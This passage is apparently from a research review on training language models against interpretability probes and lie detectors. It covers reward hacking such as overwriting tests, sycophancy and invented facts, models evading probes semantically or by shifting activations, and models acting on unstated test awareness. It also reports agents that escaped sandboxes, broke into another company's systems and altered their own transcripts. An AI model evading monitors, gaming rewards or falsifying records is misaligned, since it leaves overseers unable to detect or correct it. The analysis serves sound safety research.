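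Absorption is evidence to the contrary, since unlabelled virology knowledge moved into the region that developers had chosen. Gradient routing makes something easier to learn in a chosen region, while BLOCK-EM only blocks learning in one region, so the model can still learn the same thing elsewhere. But Cloud and colleagues trained their models from scratch, and a model that has already learned a behaviour elsewhere may be less likely to relearn it in the chosen region.

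The model was still readable after misalignment returned in BLOCK-EM. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on that model and found new features at the same layer that could steer the misaligned behaviour. Blocking these together with the original 20 kept misalignment consistently lower in another long run. But to find the new features, they first had to let a model become misaligned and recognise the misalignment from its answers.

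## Whether training against a probe teaches honesty or concealment

BLOCK-EM penalised features through the loss, so gradients flowed directly into the activations that the penalty measured. A reward based on a probe gives the model much less information about the probe. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that this difference largely determines whether the model learns to behave honestly or to evade the probe.

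### The ratio argument

Reinforcement learning selects among answers that a model already produces. If an accurate probe passes 16 of 32 attempts, almost all of those 16 passed because the model didn't cheat, so rewarding them strengthens honesty more than evasion. In the post's example, cheating or not cheating explains 99 per cent of the variation in probe scores, and evasion explains 1 per cent. If honesty and evasion are equally easy to learn, training in that case will increase honesty much faster.

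Gradients through the probe remove this advantage, because they can shift the activations directly, without relying on a sampled answer that happens to shift them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* partly confirms this. When the probe stayed fixed, the model quickly moved its activations across the probe's boundary and kept complying with harmful requests. When the researchers refitted the probe after every update so that it followed the activations, harmful compliance fell substantially, and in a separate experiment a model became more honest under pressure. However, the retrained models rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them instead. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish.

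The ratio describes a single update, but training repeats the selection hundreds of times. Consider a simple model in which each update multiplies the probability of a type of answer by $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is its average reward and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Honest attempts succeed with probability $s$ and earn 1 when they do. Cheats that the probe misses always earn 1, and cheats that it flags earn nothing. After $n$ updates, the odds of a missed cheat against an honest attempt are

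$$\frac{u_n}{h_n} = \frac{u_0}{h_0}\,e^{\eta n(1-s)}.$$

The table starts with equal numbers of cheats and honest attempts, and a probe that misses 1 cheat in 100 and raises no false alarms. It sets $s$ to 35 per cent and $\eta$ to 0.1.

| Updates | Answers that cheat | Answers that the probe flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 27% | 18% |
| 71 | 52% | 4% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.4% |

The ratio argument correctly predicts the first 40 updates. After that, the cheats that the probe misses spread, and by update 71 they are as common as honest attempts. A probe that missed 1 cheat in 1,000 would delay that point only to update 106, because the missed cheats grow exponentially. Easier problems would delay it longer, to about update 460 if honest attempts succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

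The ratio argument assumes that evasion is rare because it happens by chance. A model that reasons about the probe could evade it deliberately, and so more often. If it made one cheat in ten evasive, missed cheats would catch up with honest attempts after about 35 updates. Even a model far short of superintelligence could shorten the delay this way if it knew roughly what the probe responds to.

All of this growth comes from the task reward, which reinforces successful cheats. This is why *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* sets the condition that no capability training should happen during or after training on interpretability. A probe penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning breaks that condition, because the same updates also train the model on the task.

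The calculation also assumes that missed cheats have something in common that the model can learn to repeat. If the probe's misses were random, every kind of cheat would be equally likely to be caught. Cheats would then earn an average reward of 0.01, compared with 0.35 for honest attempts, and training would eliminate them.

### Rewards that don't train beliefs

In a comment, the person who wrote *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks four ways to use a probe in training. The worst is to train the model with gradients through the probe. The next is a reward from a probe on the live model, followed by a reward from a probe on a frozen copy. The best is a design Byrnes described in February 2026, in which the reward never trains the part of the system that the probe reads.

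Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* takes the idea from the human brain. People feel distress when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward must respond to something inside their learned model of the world. The reward is therefore a form of training on internal states. Yet people don't escape the distress by losing the ability to recognise suffering. Byrnes argues that "the loop doesn't close" because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. It improves beliefs by predicting what happens, and uses rewards to train desires, which assign a score to each thought or plan. A reward that depends on a belief therefore doesn't directly change that belief.

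Byrnes later qualified this with the example of the two deceptive plans described earlier. The reward can reinforce a plan that happens to avoid the alarm, but it can't directly create one, because it can't rewrite beliefs. Byrnes also thinks that people do evade their own social instincts, for instance by turning their attention away from things that trigger an unpleasant feeling. They still understand the situation, but that understanding no longer triggers the feeling.

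A language model has no such division, and one reward can update all of its weights. A commenter suggested using gradient routing so that rewards based on interpretability update only the parameters responsible for desires. It isn't clear that such parameters exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable. Developers can already use a frozen copy of the model as a crude substitute. The reward never changes the copy, just as it wouldn't change Byrnes's belief system. But that belief system would keep learning from its predictions, while the frozen copy falls further behind the policy as training continues.

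### Three environments and a live probe

Wong and colleagues tested the ratio argument under harder conditions, with probes that read the live model. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without letting it write out its reasoning. Each update used 16 answers to each of 16 prompts. They ran every experiment ten times, each time with the data in a different order. Runs lasted 400 updates in two environments and 200 in the third. Nobody had prompted or fine-tuned the model to cheat beforehand.

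| Environment | What earns reward | How the model can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the tests |
| Medical questions | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Endorsing the patient's mistaken diagnosis |
| Biographies | Number of facts (counted double), share of them that are true, quality of writing | Inventing facts |

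For programming, the researchers used a probe trained on general examples of deception, which caught about half of the cheats before training. They also tested a larger language model as a judge, which read only the text and caught 67 per cent of cheats. Each flag lowered the reward by 3.0, the same amount that passing the tests added. They counted a run as hacking if cheats outnumbered correct answers, or if correct answers fell below half their original rate.

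With either monitor, the model still hacked in most runs. The model trained with the judge ended up slightly better at programming than before training, and the one trained with the probe ended up slightly worse. Both were far worse at programming than a model trained without the loophole.

The researchers ran the probe on the same answers in the original and trained models to find out how the trained model evaded it. A low score in both indicates semantic evasion, and a lower score in the trained model than in the original indicates representation evasion. In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first. Representation evasion began only after cheating had become dominant, so it can't explain the rise in cheating. By the end of training, the probe's scores, which run from 0 to 1, had fallen by an average of 0.24 on identical text. A developer who tested only the finished model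 would see both kinds of evasion and could easily blame the wrong one for the cheating.

### How activations shift without a gradient

Earlier work had suggested that a reward penalty wouldn't cause this shift. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* reviews *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study in which Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues proved that standard reinforcement learning sends no gradient through the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* also cites a finding that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable if no gradient passes through it.

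Activations can still change as a side effect of training. When an update makes a low-scoring answer more likely, it strengthens the internal states that led to that answer, which may then accompany other answers too. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations shifted this way even without a probe penalty. After ordinary reinforcement learning that highly rewarded hardcoding test answers, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Adding a probe penalty didn't increase the shift.

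In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, the penalty does seem to have caused the shift in activations. When they screened out flagged answers instead of penalising them, some runs still learned to cheat, but the activations didn't shift. The task may explain the difference from the earlier study. The review warned in July 2026 that penalties might push harder on activations when honest solutions are difficult to find, and Qwen3-4B initially solved only about 20 per cent of the programming problems. The KL penalty was also weak. Taufeeque and colleagues had found that strong KL and probe penalties together made honest policies much more likely in all four models they studied, because both cheating and elaborate excuses for it were improbable under the original model.

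### Random errors and the price of cheating

Wong and colleagues also built simulated monitors by reversing some of the true labels at random, so that the monitors' mistakes followed no pattern a model could learn. Simulated monitors with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy suppressed cheating and preserved performance at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. This strongly supports the idea that predictable errors are more damaging than errors in general.

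Random errors change only how much cheating earns on average. With a monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time, a cheat earns

$$0.5 + 3.0 - 0.9 \times 3.0 = 0.8.$$

When cheating usually breaks out, the model solves about 35 per cent of problems honestly. Since the monitor also wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest attempts, an attempt earns

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3.0 - 0.1 \times 3.0 = 1.25.$$

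On average, then, honest answers earn more reward. But the training method compares answers to the same problem, and some problems are much harder than others. With a monitor of accuracy $a$, cheating earns more reward than honesty on any problem that the model solves less than $2(1-a)$ of the time.

| Monitor's accuracy | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for trying | Cheating pays more if the solve rate is below |
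|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | 100% |

A weak monitor isn't safe just because its errors are random. In *Steering RL Training*, an earlier version of the experiment from December 2025, one of the runs with a simulated 90 per cent monitor ended in heavy cheating. Cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, less than a correct answer but more than the 0.5 for a failed one, so training favoured cheating on problems the model couldn't solve. Raising the penalty to 4.0 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have punished honest answers more when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

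Easier problems let a model earn more reward honestly, without any change to the monitor. When Wong and colleagues used problems that the model initially solved 49 per cent of the time, it hacked in 60 per cent of unmonitored runs, compared with all of them on the hard set. Cheating also appeared about 70 updates later. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found the same effect by limiting how many correct answers counted in each update. The models first tried to cheat and failed, then attempted honest solutions, then went back to cheating and succeeded. They went back sooner when fewer correct answers counted.

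### Suppression and drift

A monitor has to affect the reward enough that cheating no longer raises it. Wong and colleagues measured a monitor's influence as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward during the first 20 updates, before cheating emerged. Across different penalty sizes, thresholds and scoring rules, greater influence was associated with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65). It was also associated, much more weakly, with a larger drop in the probe's scores on the same text (−0.24).

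Small or infrequent penalties failed because the model learned to cheat despite them, without first having to evade the monitor. The researchers also tested a much larger penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the value of a correct answer. In 40 per cent of those runs, the model almost stopped giving correct answers and produced useless ones that the probe didn't flag. The penalty had become such a large part of the reward that avoiding it mattered more than solving problems.

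Screening prevented the shift in activations but not semantic evasion, and it brought no benefit with judges. It can fail even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues dropped every true cheat from training, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Their definition of a cheat required the answer to be wrong, so they kept answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. Training rewarded those answers and made overwriting more common. A penalty trains the model against cheating, while screening only removes the examples it detects. In the two other environments, they therefore combined screening with a lower threshold to remove borderline answers as well.

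A narrow probe worked better than the general one. The researchers trained it on answers from three unmonitored runs in which the model had learned to cheat, then repeated those runs with the data in the same order and the probe in the reward. The model didn't cheat in any of the repeated runs, and the probe's scores didn't shift. When the data was in a new order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores on identical text fell by 0.32, at least as much as the general probe's had. Few developers could afford to run a large training job once to collect cheats and then repeat it exactly.

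This qualifies the early evidence for the ratio argument. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty from a narrow probe eliminated hacking in all three runs, even though the probe was only about 80 per cent accurate during training. The post that made the argument apparently relied on this result. But those runs lasted 200 updates, half as long as the later ones, and used a probe trained on the same kind of cheating. The later study shows that the result doesn't extend to a general deception probe, and that a narrow probe can lose accuracy while the model behaves well.

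In one run with the general probe set at a low threshold, the probe flagged about 60 per cent of answers early in training, and every flag was a false alarm. The model never learned to cheat, but it could still increase its reward by avoiding false alarms, and by the end its activations had shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. When the researchers tested the probe on cheats from other runs, it caught 48 per cent, down from 89 per cent before training. If the model had started cheating later, the probe would have missed about half of its cheats, even though the model had no cheating to conceal during training.

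### Medical answers and biographies

Wong and colleagues then tried to improve the monitors in the other two environments. They lowered the thresholds and replaced some difficult prompts with easier ones. They also used probes to screen answers rather than penalise them, and used a more capable model as the judge. The table shows how much less often the trained model exploited the reward than a model trained without a monitor.

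| Environment | Monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | 22 points less |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | 23 points less |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | 9 points less |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | 86 points less |

In the medical environment, both improved monitors brought sycophancy down to the rate of a model trained without the loophole. With the probe, medical accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But the probe was a poor classifier. At the threshold that worked best, it caught 75 per cent of sycophantic answers and wrongly flagged 48 per cent of the others, which screening then discarded. This suggests that a weak probe can still be useful if developers can spare the data and don't penalise the model for false alarms.

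The biography probe did much worse. It had caught 68 per cent of hallucinations on its own test data but only about 30 per cent of the exploitative biographies that emerged during training. The improved judge stopped the exploitation almost completely, but the resulting model was still less accurate than one trained without the loophole. A fact-checker could confirm 32 per cent of the resulting model's claims, compared with 49 per cent for the model trained without the loophole and 11 per cent for an unmonitored model.

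The judge did about as well as the probe on medical questions and far better on biographies, so these results don't favour internal states over text. Wu and Tang found an advantage for internal states on a programming task much like that of Wong and colleagues. They computed a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. One sentence in each pair described an honest approach and the other an illegitimate shortcut. They then penalised answers whose activations pointed further than average in that direction. This reduced cheating from 79 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-4B. In the two models where they also tested a text judge, cheating rates were 25 and 15 per cent with their method, against 32 and 24 per cent with the judge.

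Several differences may explain the better result. The shortcut direction distinguished cheats from other answers with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for the deception probe that Wong and colleagues used. A deception direction tracked cheating much less closely in Wu and Tang's models too. Wu and Tang also scored each answer relative to others, so a model that lowered all its scores equally would gain nothing. But their runs lasted only 200 updates, and they checked the direction's stability only in models trained without the penalty. They also appear to misdescribe their method, writing that the score comes from the last token of the prompt, which would give every answer to a problem the same score.

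### Why frozen copies gave better results

The probes in *Features as Rewards* stayed accurate, and the policy mostly improved instead of evading them. Those probes read a frozen copy of the model, which prevents representation evasion but not semantic evasion. In the programming runs, semantic evasion came first and was enough for cheating to become established, so a frozen copy alone would probably not have prevented it.

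The incentives also differed. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* points out that a model can easily find honest answers that score well by stating what it knows and admitting ignorance about the rest. In the programming environment, honest attempts at hard problems usually failed, while cheating always passed.

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) provides another example where the unwanted behaviour earned no extra reward. They trained models to stop padding their reasoning after settling on an answer. To label the padding, they interrupted a model after every step to ask for its answer, and counted everything it wrote after the first correct one as padding. They trained a probe on a frozen copy of the model to recognise these steps. Answers with a high probe score received no reward and were left out of the update.

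In programming, the share of heavily padded answers fell from 27 to 8 per cent. In tasks that required software tools, the probe flagged 47 per cent of the planning steps in an average answer, down from 53 per cent, and about 85 per cent of answers still contained at least one flagged step. The paper also reports reductions of 100 and 50 per cent in two other areas, but padding was already rare there, at about three and eight answers in 500. A judge with no access to the probe rated 73 per cent of the programming answers as free of padding, up from 49 per cent. The probe still separated padded from unpadded programming answers perfectly after training. Padding earned no reward, so removing it did not reduce the model's reward.

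The table compares these studies with the lie-detector experiments described earlier.

| Study | Model that the probe read | Did the unwanted behaviour pay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen copy | No | Fewer false claims, probes still accurate |
| Parekh and Goyal | Frozen copy | No | Less padding, probe still accurate |
| Cundy and Gleave | Frozen copy | Yes | Honesty with good detectors, semantic evasion with weak ones |
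| Wong and colleagues | Live model | Yes | Semantic evasion, then representation evasion |
| Wu and Tang | Live model | Yes | Much less cheating over a shorter run |

Cundy and Gleave's experiment is the most informative comparison because it used a frozen copy and still produced evasion when lying was rewarded. The incentive therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. None of these studies varied both while keeping everything else the same, so the table can't show how much each contributes. Other researchers have rewarded models specifically for defeating monitors, and the models often succeeded, but this is weak evidence about training in which honest answers can also earn a high reward.

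### How superficial the probe's target is

A probe's target is superficial if the model could change it and still do what developers want to prevent. Training can then easily remove the signal. If the probe instead reads something the model needs to cheat, the model can evade the probe only by finding another way to cheat or by becoming worse at cheating. The harm from training on a probe should therefore depend on how much the model would lose by changing what the probe reads, compared with how much reward it would gain.

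A probe can be highly accurate without detecting what developers want it to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted on prompts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In these examples, the true answer is always the one the task calls for, so a probe may have learned to read either. On one set of prompts, two probes were both perfect on new truthful examples, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same trials designed to distinguish the two possibilities. If developers used a probe that read the prescribed answer to reward a model, the model might learn to pay more attention to instructions without becoming more honest.

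General deception is also a doubtful target because a model can cheat without representing the cheating as deceptive. In the study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the share of responses that endorsed hardcoding as acceptable rose from 10–40 per cent to 45–65 per cent over training. The general deception probes became unreliable, but a new probe trained on hardcoding still detected it perfectly. The old probes may have failed because the models had come to classify hardcoding as legitimate rather than dishonest. That would be neither honesty nor concealment, and penalising internal signs of deception would not stop such a model from cheating.

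Developers can test a target before training on it by ablating the direction that the probe reads and checking whether the model still cheats. If it does, the model doesn't need that direction, and penalizing it will probably teach evasion. Passing this test isn't enough, because training can change what the model relies on. The 20 features in BLOCK-EM did affect misalignment when researchers changed them, but longer training brought the misalignment back through other features.

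## Whether an independent check can survive

When misalignment returned during the long BLOCK-EM runs, Ustaomeroglu and Qu could see it in the model's answers. Developers can't detect dishonesty that way in a model that lies well. To find out whether training on internal states made the model honest or taught it to hide its dishonesty, they need another internal measurement that still works after that training.

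### Cheap tools for training, expensive tools for testing

In Goodfire's essay, McGrath proposes using one set of interpretability tools in training and a different set to test the result. A training tool has to score every answer the model writes, so it must use little compute on each, while a thorough test can use more because it only has to happen once, before release. In the programming runs by Wong and colleagues, the model wrote about 100,000 answers during training (256 in each of 400 updates). An auditor who examined 1,000 answers could use about 100 times as much compute on each one for the same total.

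McGrath suggests using sparse autoencoders and similar decompositions for training, and activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model at length with many interpretability tools for testing. An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations in words, so an auditor can ask it anything, such as what might be influencing a response. This makes it much like the reporter in the vault example, and it could fail in the same way, by giving the answer that a person who saw the conversation would expect.

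McGrath also points out a limit to the proposal. The most successful interpretability tools so far learn a sparse dictionary, which assumes that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions. If training changes a computation so that this assumption no longer holds, all of these tools may fail to detect it. McGrath trusts oracles more because they are flexible enough to read representations that simpler tools can't.

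A test tool is useful only if it catches what the training tool misses. Suppose each tool catches 90 of 100 kinds of lie, and training removes every kind that the training tool catches, leaving ten. If the tools' misses are unrelated, the test tool will catch about nine of those ten. If eight of its ten misses are also misses of the training tool, it will catch only two. The test tool catches 90 of the original 100 in both cases, so developers should measure it on the lies that the training tool misses.

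*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares an oracle with a probe on eight deceptive models that denied having hidden goals. The oracle's AUC was higher on three models (by 0.15 to 0.19), lower on one (by 0.06) and about the same on four. This suggests that the two tools have somewhat different weaknesses, although the comparison doesn't show how often they missed the same lie.

The oracle was unreliable at a strict threshold. When the threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest answers, it caught only 18 of 282 lies from one model, even though it had beaten the probe on that model by AUC. On the other seven models, it caught between 13 and 99 per cent of lies. The oracle and the probe also weren't compared on equal terms. The oracle read every layer at every position, while the probe read six layers over the last exchange, but the oracle was trained on the base model's activations,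 not the deceptive models'.

An oracle may also be less independent than a probe. *Telling FIBS* warns that oracles share so much machinery with the base model that they may not be immune to collusion. An oracle built from the model it inspects could share that model's aims, whereas a logistic regression probe has no aims.

Fitting an oracle to the changed model can cause a different problem. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on the activations of models that were keeping a word secret. The secret word was present throughout training, and it could become the concept the oracle failed to name. An oracle fitted to a model that always deceives in the same way might develop a similar blind spot, so auditors would have to test the oracle too.

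### Checking with held-out probes

Nanda did not know whether training against a probe would break activation oracles. Wehner and Fritz tested a simpler setup, using probes both to train the model and to check it. In their toxicity experiments, they kept two probes out of training and fitted two new ones afterwards. Before training, about 22 per cent of the model's replies were toxic.

| Training method | Toxic replies afterwards | AUC of training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of refitted probes |
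|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier ranks replies | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe ranks replies | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes rank replies | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| The same, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

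Putting one probe in the loss made that probe slightly less accurate, but a new probe worked as well as before. Nanda expected this result from training against a frozen probe. But the penalty had little effect on behaviour, reducing toxic replies only from 38 to 35 in 100.

The held-out probes were of the same kind as the training probes and read the same layer, but Wehner and Fritz had fitted them to different replies. The average cosine between two probes' weight vectors was 0.25. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ have equal length and training moves the activations directly against $w_1$, then

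$$\Delta(w_2 \cdot h) = \cos\theta\;\Delta(w_1 \cdot h),$$

so the held-out probe's score falls only a quarter as far. This would protect it from small shifts. But two random directions in a space of over 1,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the probes still had a good deal in common.

AUC can also hide damage that matters to an auditor. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the probes' scores but mostly left toxic replies ranked above harmless ones, which is all that AUC measures. An auditor who kept the old threshold would miss more toxic replies, and setting a new one would require fresh labelled examples.

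Probes lost the most accuracy after training that used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that ranking replies by a probe gives the model an incentive to preserve the features the probe detects. That explanation is doubtful, because in both versions of the training the model learns only from ranked pairs of texts. The result may be partly noise, since they ran each experiment once. The refitted probes also did worse than the old ones, which is odd. But Taufeeque and colleagues also found that general deception probes failed after ordinary reinforcement learning without a probe penalty. Keeping a probe out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will still work afterwards.

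A working probe doesn't establish what the model has learned, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that probes show what information can be decoded from a model's activations, not whether the model uses that information. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether their model had stopped reasoning in a toxic way or had kept the same representations while writing milder replies.

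Researchers can sometimes answer that kind of question with a separate tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in models before and after other researchers had trained the models to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Reading neurons requires no additional training or labels, so it may avoid some of the weaknesses that trained tools share, although neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The result is encouraging for McGrath's proposal because a tool that had played no part in training exposed the apparent concealment, but nobody had trained these models to evade an audit of their neurons.

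### Frozen and refitted probes

Nanda worries more about a probe that developers keep refitting during training than about one that stays fixed. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* objected to this distinction. When developers add a probe to the loss, the model may improve without changing its representations, change them in a way a refitted probe can follow, or change them so that even a refitted probe fails. Nanda seems willing to risk the last outcome once, but not again after a refit. The commenter asked why a change that a refitted probe can follow should make one it can't follow more likely, when it could just as well predict another that it can.

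Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable". This can be true even if the commenter is right about each step. Let $q$ be the chance that training between two refits makes the property unreadable. After $n$ rounds, the chance that this has happened is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 1 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent after one round and 63 per cent after 100. Refitting probably also raises $q$. Once a model evades a frozen probe, training no longer rewards it for moving its activations further, but refitting lets the probe detect them again, so training pushes the model to keep changing them.

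In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, new probes still worked after continuous refitting, so $q$ must have been very small. Even a small $q$ could matter in a long training run. If it were 0.01 per cent, 5,000 refits would carry a 39 per cent risk. A fixed probe avoids refitting, but it failed in those experiments. Developers who put a probe in the loss may therefore have to choose between a fixed probe that barely works and refitting, which puts later checks at greater risk.

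Another commenter guessed that using a probe as a reward would do more lasting damage than training on gradients through it, because reinforcement learning might teach the model to evade many probes, while gradients would mostly teach it to evade that one. Nanda, who is less worried about rewards, replied that someone should run the experiment.

### Keeping the detector out of the reward

Developers can also act on a detector's readings without making them part of the reward or the loss. For example, they can repair the training tasks that the model has learned to exploit, then rewind and resume training. In the comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* that proposes this, developers look through the updates where the internal measure of reward hacking rose, pick out the tasks that the model has suddenly begun to pass, and read its answers to find the trick. Before resuming,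 they fix every task with the same fault, build a classifier that recognises the trick, and check what else the model can suddenly solve.

Repairing the tasks has an important advantage over penalising the model. Suppose that 50 tasks contain loopholes and the detector notices the cheating on 45 of them. Under a penalty, all 50 loopholes stay open, and the model can earn full reward on any of those tasks by finding a cheat that the detector misses. Repair closes the loopholes in the 45 tasks, so no kind of cheat can exploit them. The other five stay open unless the developers recognise the same fault in them.

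The commenter argues that undetectable cheating would then have to arise "by pure chance", because training never gave the model an incentive to hide. The commenter is right about the incentive to hide, but the five open loopholes still reward cheating. If the model happens to exploit one of them in a way the detector can't catch, training will reinforce it.

Repair also takes computation and skilled work. If each kind of cheating takes 40 updates to become noticeable, and developers find ten kinds one after another, they discard 400 updates, as many as in one of Wong and colleagues' programming runs. The method can only remove behaviour that comes from faulty tasks, so it may not remove a hidden aim that a model already has when reinforcement learning starts.

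In another comment on the same post, the commenter credits the idea to Herbie Bradley and argues that tests become less reliable with use, even when developers use them only to choose between models or to fix tasks. Eventually, keeping the detector out of training gives the same result as including it would. The commenter thinks developers should then train on it, because they have little left to lose.

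It is hard to tell when a detector has stopped working, because a broken detector rarely flags anything and neither does a good one on an honest model. Developers need another working test to distinguish the two cases. They can do without the old detector if they have such a test. Otherwise, they may give up their last useful check because they wrongly believe it has stopped working.

Some people who accept training on a detector at the very end would also require the company to keep the version from before that step and publish it as widely as the final one. They reason that the last step should not make the model worse, so an audit of the earlier version gives an upper limit on how bad the final one is. This fails if the last step creates a new problem. The company could also run both versions on the same high-stakes work and monitor the earlier one's internal states. If the earlier version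 began to do something harmful, developers could still catch it with a working detector, and the better-behaved final version might hinder it.

This plan requires a company to release a model that it knows behaves worse than its final one. Running both versions costs roughly twice as much, and doing so is only safe if the company shuts both down when it catches the earlier one misbehaving. The company would also have to stop training the final version for new capabilities, a serious restriction for any company that regularly updates its models. The benefit is that the model is trained against the detector only once, although any bad habits the detector misses will remain.

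### What audits now read from internal states

These precautions are useful only if there is a test worth protecting. In February 2026, Nanda considered it unsettled whether there was one. Nanda trusted none of the existing lie detectors and called Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards (the safety reports published with new models) "experimental and non-load-bearing".

Detectors had already done very well on artificial cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on sleeper agents, models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. The team computed a direction from pairs of prompts built around questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. But triggered prompts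 stand out along many directions in these models, so this is weak evidence that the same detector would find misbehaviour that arose naturally or that training had taught a model to hide.

Anthropic has since used a more expressive tool on a real model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction match the original. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

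By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting a measurement of this kind for successive models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

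This affects how much weight anyone should give to the rest of the audit. If a model often acts on its belief that it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. But cheema objects that the system card's wording leaves unclear even how common this awareness was, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether, or by how much, it made the model behave better or worse.

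Training could also easily spoil this measurement. If Anthropic penalised a future model for internal signs of recognising a test, a fall in the figure would be weak evidence of a real change without a second tool to confirm it, and the company would know less about its behavioural tests than it does now.

Anthropic's plans suggest that it expects to depend more on internal states. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the company's interpretability team has moved from the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks towards research that can help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is the need to investigate real incidents, which often can't be explained without knowing what the model was "thinking"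 when it acted. However, Lindsey lists improving and evaluating methods of monitoring internal states as urgent, along with deploying them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques, not only internal ones, are poorly understood.

Investigators elsewhere have had to work without evidence from models' internal states. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that the 91-page report by the evaluator METR didn't contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". OpenAI's own 51-page report didn't contain them either. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, although the agents had looked for ways to falsify them. METR found that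 the agents had succeeded in making small alterations to roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

Developers can often recover activations after an incident by running the transcript through the same model again. But in this case METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. An altered transcript would also produce different activations from those the model had when it acted. To use internal states as evidence, a company would have to record them at the time, or keep both the model and a transcript that its agents cannot edit.

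## Whether competition will force the practice

A developer that keeps its lie detector out of training needs extra labels, discards some computation and leaves some problems unfixed. Its rivals may decide not to accept these disadvantages. One argument for research on the method is that if internal-state signals make models cheaper to train or better to use, some developer will train on them, so safety researchers should learn how to do it well.

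Cundy and Gleave think it is generally unwise to optimise against monitoring metrics. But they think developers will probably adopt schemes like theirs to save money, and they expect lie detectors to be used in training more often as lies become harder for reviewers to spot. They therefore tried to find out when such schemes produce honest models.

A company could even adopt the scheme without meaning to. Suppose it gives its ordinary reviewers a probe that flags answers that look deceptive. The reviewers read those answers more carefully and mark down the lies they find. The preference data now depend on the probe, and so does any model that learns from them. Cundy and Gleave point out that this is equivalent to their own scheme, with the same people serving as both the cheap and the expensive reviewers.

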